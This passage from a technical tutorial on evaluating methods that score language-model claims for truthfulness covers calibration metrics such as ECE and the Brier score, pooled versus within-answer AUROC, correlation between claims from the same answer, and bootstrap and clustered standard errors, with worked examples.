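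In their survey, Liang and colleagues place calibration metrics and scoring rules in separate families from ranking metrics. The usual calibration metric is *expected calibration error* (ECE). To calculate it, we sort the claims into groups with similar scores, such as 0.6 to 0.8, and compare the average score in each group with the share of claims that are supported:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of all claims in the group) × |average score − share supported|.

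The *Brier score* is a scoring rule and needs no groups. With supported claims counted as 1 and unsupported claims as 0,

Brier score = average of (truth value − label)².

Lower is better for both, and 0 is perfect. For the ten claims, with groups 0.2 wide, the results are:

| Scores | AUROC | Accuracy at 0.5 | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| All halved | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
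| 0.60 for every claim | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 |

Halving the scores makes both calibration results worse. In the last row, every claim gets the base rate as its score. This is perfectly calibrated because 60% of the claims are true, but it doesn't help a reader decide which ones, so ECE isn't enough on its own. The Brier score penalises this lack of separation as well as poor calibration. A constant score equal to the base rate *b* has a Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*), so useful probabilities should have a lower one.

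ECE also depends on how we group the claims. With all ten claims in one group, it is 0.09, because the average score is 0.69 and 60% of the claims are supported. With groups 0.1 wide, it rises to 0.28, mostly because several groups contain only one claim, so their supported share is either 0% or 100%. Larger test sets reduce this problem but don't remove it. In a group of 100 claims, of which 80% should be true, the observed share still has a standard error of four percentage points.

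Bouchard and colleagues measured calibration as well as ranking. Their best scorers had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.80 on claims and 0.57 to 0.72 on sentences, but few claim-level scorers had an ECE below 0.1. Here are some of their results on biographies, with the constant score calculated from the share of correct claims:

| Scorer | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AUROC | ECE | Brier score | GPT-4o, AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
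|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness centrality | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Entailment | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| PageRank | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Same score for every claim | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.16 |

PageRank is the clearest case of good ranking with very poor calibration. It scores each claim by how often a random walk through the graph of claims and answers reaches it. The scores add up to 1 over the whole graph, so each one is close to zero. About 72% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims were correct, which explains the ECE of 0.71. Isotonic regression on labelled claims could correct most of this error without changing the ranking much.

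Entailment ranks GPT-4o's claims fairly well, but its Brier score of 0.19 is worse than the 0.16 we would get by giving every claim a 79% chance of being correct. Verbalized confidence has the same ECE as closeness centrality on the same claims, yet it is much worse at picking out the false ones.

A low ECE can be partly luck. One scorer counts how often repeated answers to a question match exactly. On Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, its ECE was 0.42 for claims but 0.10 for sentences. Exact matches are probably rare, so its scores tend to be low, which puts them closer to the accuracy of the sentences, only 46% of which were correct.

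Evaluations of truth methods often concentrate on ranking. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists only ranking evaluations for most methods that compare several sampled answers, including semantic entropy and Eccentricity. For Bayesian methods, which treat a model's parameters as uncertain, it lists calibration, sometimes together with ranking. Some comparisons cover both. Ou and colleagues tested 21 methods on ranking and calibration, and in Bouchard and colleagues' results on biographies, semantic entropy had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.16 and 0.23 for claims. Because AUROC measures only ranking, a high AUROC alone doesn't justify showing a method's scores to readers as percentages.

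Those percentages must be fitted on one set of labelled claims and tested on another. If isotonic regression is tested on the same data it was fitted to, with one bin per fitted value, its ECE is always zero, even when the fit mostly reflects chance. If the labels come from SAFE, a calibrated 80% is only the chance that SAFE would label the claim as supported.

### Choosing a metric

Filtering shows why it helps to choose a metric based on how the predictions will be used. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scored half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. By these figures, the filter deleted about 27 correct claims and 23 incorrect ones for every 100 original claims. Precision alone doesn't measure the loss of correct claims, and AUROC gives neither that loss nor the precision after filtering.

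| Purpose | What to report | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compare truth methods with no particular use in mind | AUROC, plus PRR based on deletion if false claims with very high scores matter most | The same labelled claims for every method, with enough of both classes |
| Flag claims for a person to check | Recall at an acceptable false-alarm rate, and precision at the expected share of false claims | Calibration claims to set the threshold, separate test claims, and an estimate of the share of false claims in real use |
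| Filter claims out of an answer | Precision of the claims kept, and the share of supported claims kept | Calibration and test claims from the kind of answers that the filter will edit |
| Minimise the cost of errors | Total penalty at the chosen threshold | As for filtering, plus the relative cost of the two errors |
| Show a probability to a reader | Brier score compared with a constant score, and ECE with its grouping stated, alongside AUROC | Labelled claims to fit the probabilities, and separate test claims with many examples at each score level |

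## Are the claims independent, and does it matter?

Some claims from Andrew Shue's biography are near-copies. "Andrew Shue is a producer" and "Andrew Shue has worked as a producer" should get the same label, and most truth methods will give them similar scores, so the second adds almost nothing to a test. The three claims about *Mallrats* are nearly as closely linked, because all of them are false if Shue wasn't in the film. An evaluation that treats every claim as a separate sample counts these as five samples, even though they depend on only two facts.

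In a small test, this kind of repetition can change the result a lot. If the decomposer had split A3 in the ten-claim example into three false claims, each with A3's score of 0.88, AUROC would have fallen from 0.79 to 0.64. Only 23 of 36 pairs would have been in the right order. If it had split B4 into three instead, AUROC would have risen to 0.86. The truth method is equally good in both cases, and AUROC differs only because a different false statement counts three times.

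### Other links between claims

Claims from one answer also share a subject. A language model is usually more accurate about a famous person than an obscure one, so its claims about the famous person tend to be true together, as in Answer A of the ten-claim example.

The labels can share evidence too. SAFE searches separately for each claim, but searches about the same person often return the same few pages. A cast list for *Mallrats* would settle all three claims about the film, and an error on one page could make several labels wrong.

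Methods that predict truth by checking every claim against the same sampled answers create a similar link between the claims' scores. If several samples repeat an invented career, all the false claims about that career get high scores.

Errors can also cause further errors. In SALT, the benchmark with computed answers, Amit and colleagues found that when 15% of the earlier items in an answer were wrong, the next item was right only about half the time. Their experiment with altered answers, described earlier, showed that wrong items themselves lower later accuracy, though hard problems could also contribute to the pattern by causing errors throughout an answer.

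### Does it matter where a claim appears?

If errors build up within an answer, later claims should be false more often, and a method for predicting truth might do worse on them. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) tested this on claims from long answers. They note that standard metrics assume claims are independent, although many claims in their data come from the same answer.

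Their study compares 18 methods that judge a claim without searching the web or seeing the answer it came from. To test the effect of position, they used Llama 3.1-8B's answers to requests about subjects that aren't on Wikipedia. They grouped the answers by length and converted each claim's position to a number from 0 (start of the answer) to 1 (end). They then calculated AUROC at each position for verbalized confidence and for INTRA, their own classifier, which uses the model's internal activations.

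| Answer length | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to 6 claims | INTRA was better at most positions, significantly so at about 0.15–0.35 and 0.55–0.95 |
| 7 to 12 claims | Verbalized confidence was better overall, significantly so at several early and late positions |
| Longer | Too few answers for a significant difference at any position |

Vazhentsev and colleagues found no systematic rise in false claims towards the end of an answer, and neither method got worse at later positions. This is reassuring for short answers, but the biographies in FactScore-Bio average 26 claims for GPT-4o-mini and 35 for Llama-3-8B, so most of them probably belong in the longest group. On SALT, whose answers can be much longer, Amit and colleagues found higher accuracy near the start. After they adjusted for earlier errors, answer length still lowered accuracy, but 95% of that drop occurred by about the 67th item.

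A test of position also can't show whether claims in the same answer are independent, because false claims could be equally common at every position and still cluster in a few answers. Each AUROC mostly compares claims from different answers, since a short answer has at most a few claims near any given position.

The results show that answer length can affect which method looks better. Across all claims in this dataset, verbalized confidence and INTRA had almost the same AUROC with Llama 3.1-8B, at 0.738 and 0.735. With more short answers, INTRA might have scored higher.

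### What does a pooled AUROC measure?

The 24 pairs behind the ten-claim example's AUROC of 0.79 are of two kinds, because the supported and the unsupported claim can come from the same answer or from different ones:

| Where the two claims come from | Pairs | In the right order | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from Answer A | 5 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Both from Answer B | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| One from each answer | 16 | 15 | 0.94 |
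| All pairs | 24 | 19 | 0.79 |

Only 4 of the 8 pairs within answers are in the right order, which is no better than guessing. The method does well overall because it tends to give higher scores to claims about the well-known person, which are more likely to be true than claims about the obscure one. If we gave every claim in Answer A that answer's average score, 0.85, and every claim in Answer B its average, 0.45, the pooled AUROC would still be 0.79. The eight pairs within answers would become ties, which count as half, and the other 16 would stay in the same order.

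Pairs within an answer matter even less in a larger test. If 50 biographies all had the same length and the same share of supported claims, only one pair in 50 would have both claims from the same biography. A method can do better on pairs from different biographies by recognising individual false claims or by recognising which biographies are unreliable, and a pooled AUROC can't separate the two.

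The second ability can be enough for a competitive result. Suppose that half of 1,000 claims are about famous people, with 90% of them supported, and half are about obscure people, with 50% supported. A method that scores every claim about a famous person 1 and every other claim 0 has an AUROC of 0.74. The best of the 15 methods tested on Llama-3-8B's biographies reached only 0.698. But this method gives every claim in a biography the same score, so a reader can't use it to decide which ones to check.

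These shares are invented, and the real methods do score claims individually. But Yaldiz et al. and Bakman et al. report pooled results, which don't show how well the methods work within a biography.

Amit and colleagues make this distinction on SALT. They call the pooled measure *macro-AUROC* and the one restricted to pairs from the same answer *micro-AUROC*, which is easy to mix up because "micro-averaging" in classification usually means pooling all the samples. The weak results within single SALT answers, described earlier, are micro-AUROCs. But the researchers' finding that word probabilities rank better than verbalized confidence comes from macro-AUROC, so it may not hold within a single answer.

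The better measure depends on the task. Someone reading one biography needs to know which of its claims are doubtful, so the ranking of claims within that biography matters most. An editor who has 50 biographies and time to check 100 claims also benefits from a method that identifies the least accurate biographies, and a pooled metric takes that into account.

Comparing only claims about equally well-known subjects can also help. Vazhentsev and colleagues did this with claims made from short answers to PopQA, a set of questions about people and things whose Wikipedia page views are known. With Llama 3.1-8B, the probability of the claim's wording had an AUROC of 0.782 over the whole test set. When they split the claims into five popularity groups, this method improved as popularity rose and failed on the least-known subjects.

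### Averaging over answers

TruthTorchLM supports both approaches. On the library's PyPI page, Yaldiz and colleagues describe *dataset-level* metrics, calculated over all the claims together, and *sample-level* metrics, calculated for each question's claims and then averaged over the questions. "Sample" here means a question with its whole answer, but in their paper it means a single claim. Their example code uses F1 at the sample level and AUROC and PRR at the dataset level, so comparisons between F1 and the other two should account for the different weighting.

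For the ten claims, the two approaches give these results, with a threshold of 0.5 for accuracy and F1:

| Metric | Answer A | Answer B | Average of the two answers | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| AUROC | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.79 |

For accuracy and F1, pooled scores differ from per-answer averages only because they weight answers differently. Pooled accuracy weights answers by their number of claims, so a biography with 60 claims counts as much as six with 10 claims each. Pooled F1 also gives extra weight to answers with many supported claims, because it ignores true negatives. Answer A has 60% of the claims but 79% of the weight in the pooled F1, whereas a per-answer average weights A and B equally.

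AUROC changes much more because averaging over answers removes all 16 pairs that compare one answer with the other. The averaged AUROC is also coarse when answers are short. Answer B has only three pairs, so without ties its AUROC can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. One way to reduce this problem is to add up the correctly ordered pairs within each answer and divide by the total number of within-answer pairs. In the example, this gives 4/8, or 0.50. Long answers with a mixture of true and false claims then have the most weight, because doubling the length of an answer roughly quadruples its number of pairs.

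If all the claims in an answer have the same label, AUROC is undefined because there are no pairs of a true and a false claim to compare. PRR is also undefined, because a perfect order is no better than a random one. Such answers are common when a model is accurate. About a quarter of the GPT-4 biographies that Mohri and Hashimoto labelled had no errors, so a per-answer AUROC would have to leave them out.

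Leaving out answers whose claims are all correct or all wrong makes the test less representative. The average then doesn't count false alarms in error-free answers. Researchers should therefore report how many answers they left out and what share of claims the method wrongly flags in error-free answers.

F1 has a similar problem when an answer has no supported claims. If a method correctly rejects every claim, its F1 is 0/0, and software that counts this as 0 gives a perfect result the lowest possible score.

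### How many independent claims is the test worth?

Related claims also make a result less precise than their number suggests. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from each household, since people who live together tend to give similar answers. They measure the loss of precision with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

Here *m* is the number of claims per answer, and *r* is the correlation between two claims from the same answer. Dividing the total number of claims by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent claims that would be equally informative.

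Llama-3-8B's 1,764 claims come from 50 biographies, so *m* is about 35. Yaldiz and colleagues don't report *r*, but if it is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 34.3 × 0.1 = 4.4 and the effective sample size is about 400.

An *r* of 0.1 doesn't require very large differences between biographies. With a base rate of 60%, it means the expected share of supported claims has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points across biographies. In the invented example, where 90% of claims are supported for famous people and 50% for obscure ones, *r* is 0.19.

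Longer answers add very little to the effective sample size once each answer has many claims. GPT-4o-mini's 1,290 claims from the same number of biographies have an effective sample size of about 370 if *r* is again 0.1. Llama-3-8B has 474 more claims, but its effective sample size is only about 28 larger. With 50 questions and an *r* of 0.1, the effective sample size can't exceed 500, however long the answers are. Using 100 questions and half as many claims from each would raise Llama-3-8B's effective sample size to about 660 without more labelling.

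The test of claim position used many more questions. Vazhentsev and colleagues kept 36,427 claims from answers to a collection of 7,917 requests. If all those requests contributed claims, each answer supplied fewer than five on average. With an *r* of 0.1, the effective sample would then be about 27,000.

### The standard error of AUROC

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, give a standard formula for the uncertainty of an AUROC. For an AUROC of *A*, with *P* supported claims and *N* unsupported ones, it is

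standard error = √{[*A*(1 − *A*) + (*P* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*N* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*P* × *N*)},

where *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). *Q*₁ is the chance that two random supported claims both score above the same unsupported claim, and *Q*₂ is the chance that one supported claim scores above two random unsupported claims. The formula needs them because pairs that share a claim are related, but it still assumes that the claims themselves are independent.

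Suppose that AUROC is 0.70 and that 60% of Llama-3-8B's 1,764 claims are supported. The formula gives a standard error of 0.012. A rough correction is to multiply this by the square root of the design effect, which gives 0.026 when *r* is 0.1. Other values of *r* give these results:

| Correlation *r* | Effective number of claims | Standard error of AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,764 | 0.012 |
| 0.02 | 1,046 | 0.016 |
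| 0.05 | 650 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 398 | 0.026 |
| 0.2 | 225 | 0.034 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.073 |

In the last row, all the claims in a biography are copies of each other, so the test gives only as much information as 50 independent claims. Even the small correlation in the second row makes the standard error about 30% larger.

The correction is rough because the design effect was derived for averages, such as accuracy or the base rate. AUROC also depends on how the scores vary between answers, and two truth methods tested on the same claims can have different design effects. The formula assumes answers of equal length, and the loss of precision is usually larger when some answers are much longer than others.

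### Comparing two methods on the same claims

On Llama-3-8B's biographies, verbalized confidence leads Eccentricity by 0.003 in AUROC. This is much smaller than the estimated standard error of either AUROC, but that alone doesn't rule out a real difference, because both methods scored the same claims and were tested against the same labels. If the 50 biographies happen to be unusually easy, both AUROCs will probably be too high, and much of that error will cancel in the difference between them.

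For example, the original method and its rival from the section on wrong labels give different scores only to B2. With correct labels, their AUROCs are 0.79 and 0.83. Both methods order 23 of the 24 pairs the same way, so the whole difference in AUROC comes from the pair of B1 and B2.

If two AUROCs have the same standard error and their estimates have a correlation of *ρ* from one test set to another, then

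standard error of the difference = standard error × √[2(1 − *ρ*)].

With a standard error of 0.026, this gives:

| Correlation *ρ* | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 |
| 0.5 | 0.026 |
| 0.8 | 0.016 |
| 0.95 | 0.008 |

Even with a correlation of 0.95, a lead of 0.003 is less than half a standard error. The lead would reach two standard errors only if the correlation were above 0.998, which is unlikely for methods as different as verbalized confidence and Eccentricity. With a correlation of 0.95, measuring such a small difference reliably would take about 1,500 biographies instead of 50.

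Verbalized confidence has a larger lead, 0.036, on GPT-4o-mini's biographies. By the same rough calculation, this lead is about 1.3 standard errors if *ρ* is 0.5 and 2.1 if *ρ* is 0.8, so we would need the individual scores and labels to know how convincing it is.

The gap of 0.062 between the best and worst methods on Llama-3-8B's biographies is 2.4 standard errors if *ρ* is 0.5. That would be fairly good evidence of a real difference if the two methods had been chosen before seeing the results. But 15 methods form 105 pairs, and the largest gap among them will often look significant by chance. Vazhentsev and colleagues corrected for this in their own tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the differences called significant.

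### Resampling whole answers

A researcher who has the scores and labels doesn't need to guess *r* or *ρ*. The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by drawing many new test sets from the original one. To preserve the links between claims, each draw should take whole questions:

1. Draw 50 questions at random from the 50 in the test set, putting each one back before the next draw. Some questions will appear more than once, and on average about 18 won't appear at all.
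2. Include every claim from each question drawn, with its label and its score from each method. If a question appears twice, include its claims twice.
3. Calculate the AUROC of each method on this new test set, and the difference between the two methods being compared.
4. Repeat these steps a few thousand times.
5. Use the standard deviation of the differences as the standard error. The range that contains the middle 95% of them is an approximate 95% confidence interval.

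The same draws work for PRR, F1 or a per-answer average, without a new formula for each. Both methods are tested on each draw, so the procedure also accounts for the correlation between their results.

Resampling individual claims instead of whole questions would separate claims from the same answer and usually make the confidence interval too narrow. For the 1,764 claims, the standard error of AUROC would again be about 0.012, however strongly the claims in each biography were related. Even resampling whole questions tends to make the interval somewhat too narrow when there are only a few dozen.

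Vazhentsev and colleagues used a bootstrap with 2,000 draws for the popularity groups and bootstrap tests for claim position, but they don't specify whether they resampled claims or whole answers. The choice probably makes little difference here, because each PopQA question produces one claim and most claims at a given position come from different answers. It would matter much more for an AUROC over all the claims from long answers.

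Questions can be related too. LongFact-Objects covers 38 topics, so Bakman and colleagues' random sample of 50 questions must include some that share a topic. If a model is much better at some topics than others, resampling whole topics rather than individual questions would give a more realistic interval for how well a truth method would do on new topics.

### Clustered standard errors

Evaluators can also calculate the uncertainty directly. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends *clustered standard errors* for language model tests with related groups of questions, such as several questions about one passage. On some popular tests, these errors were more than three times as large as the usual standard errors. Miller also recommends comparing two models by the difference in their scores on each question, for the same reason that paired comparisons help with truth methods.

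Miller's method applies to averages, so it works for the accuracy of a truth method at a fixed threshold. For each answer, add up how far its claims are above or below the overall accuracy, counting a correct prediction as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Then

clustered standard error = √(sum of the squared answer totals) / number of claims.

Suppose four answers have ten claims each, and a method classifies 10, 10, 6 and 6 of them correctly. Overall accuracy is 0.80, or an average of eight correct predictions per answer, and the four answers differ from that average by 2, 2, −2 and −2. The squares of these differences add up to 16, so the clustered standard error is √16/40, or 0.10. Treating all 40 claims as independent would give 0.063. Four answers are too few for a reliable estimate, but the example shows how uncertainty increases when errors cluster in certain answers.

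AUROC needs a different calculation because it compares claims from different answers. Obuchowski (1997), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Clustered ROC Curve Data*, developed one for medical tests that produce several results per patient. For truth methods, an answer takes the place of a patient:

1. For each supported claim, find the share of all unsupported claims that score lower. In the ten-claim example, this is 1.00 for A1 and 0.50 for B2.
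2. For each unsupported claim, find the share of all supported claims that score higher. For A3, this is 0.33.
3. Subtract the overall AUROC from each of these shares.
4. Within each answer, add up the results for the supported claims and divide by the total number of supported claims in the test set. Do the same for the unsupported claims, then add the two numbers.
5. Square each answer's total, add the squares and take the square root. Apart from a small-sample correction, this is the standard error.

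Adding the results within each answer before squaring them accounts for the dependence between claims. The total and its square are large if an answer's claims all raise AUROC or all lower it, but if some raise it and others lower it, they partly cancel. Comparing two methods requires subtracting one method's total from the other's for each answer before squaring.

### Keeping related claims out of both halves

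Dependence can also make a result too optimistic if claims from the same answer appear in both the calibration set and the test set. If a researcher splits the claims at random, "Andrew Shue is a producer" could help set a threshold and "Andrew Shue has worked as a producer" could help test it. The threshold would suit these biographies better than new ones. A trained method such as SAPLMA could benefit even more, because it might learn to recognise a person about whom the model is often wrong.

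The remedy is to assign whole questions to one set or the other. Vazhentsev and colleagues went further and split the PopQA claims so that no subject or question template appeared in both the training and test sets. The conformal methods described earlier avoid the problem by using each answer as a single calibration sample.
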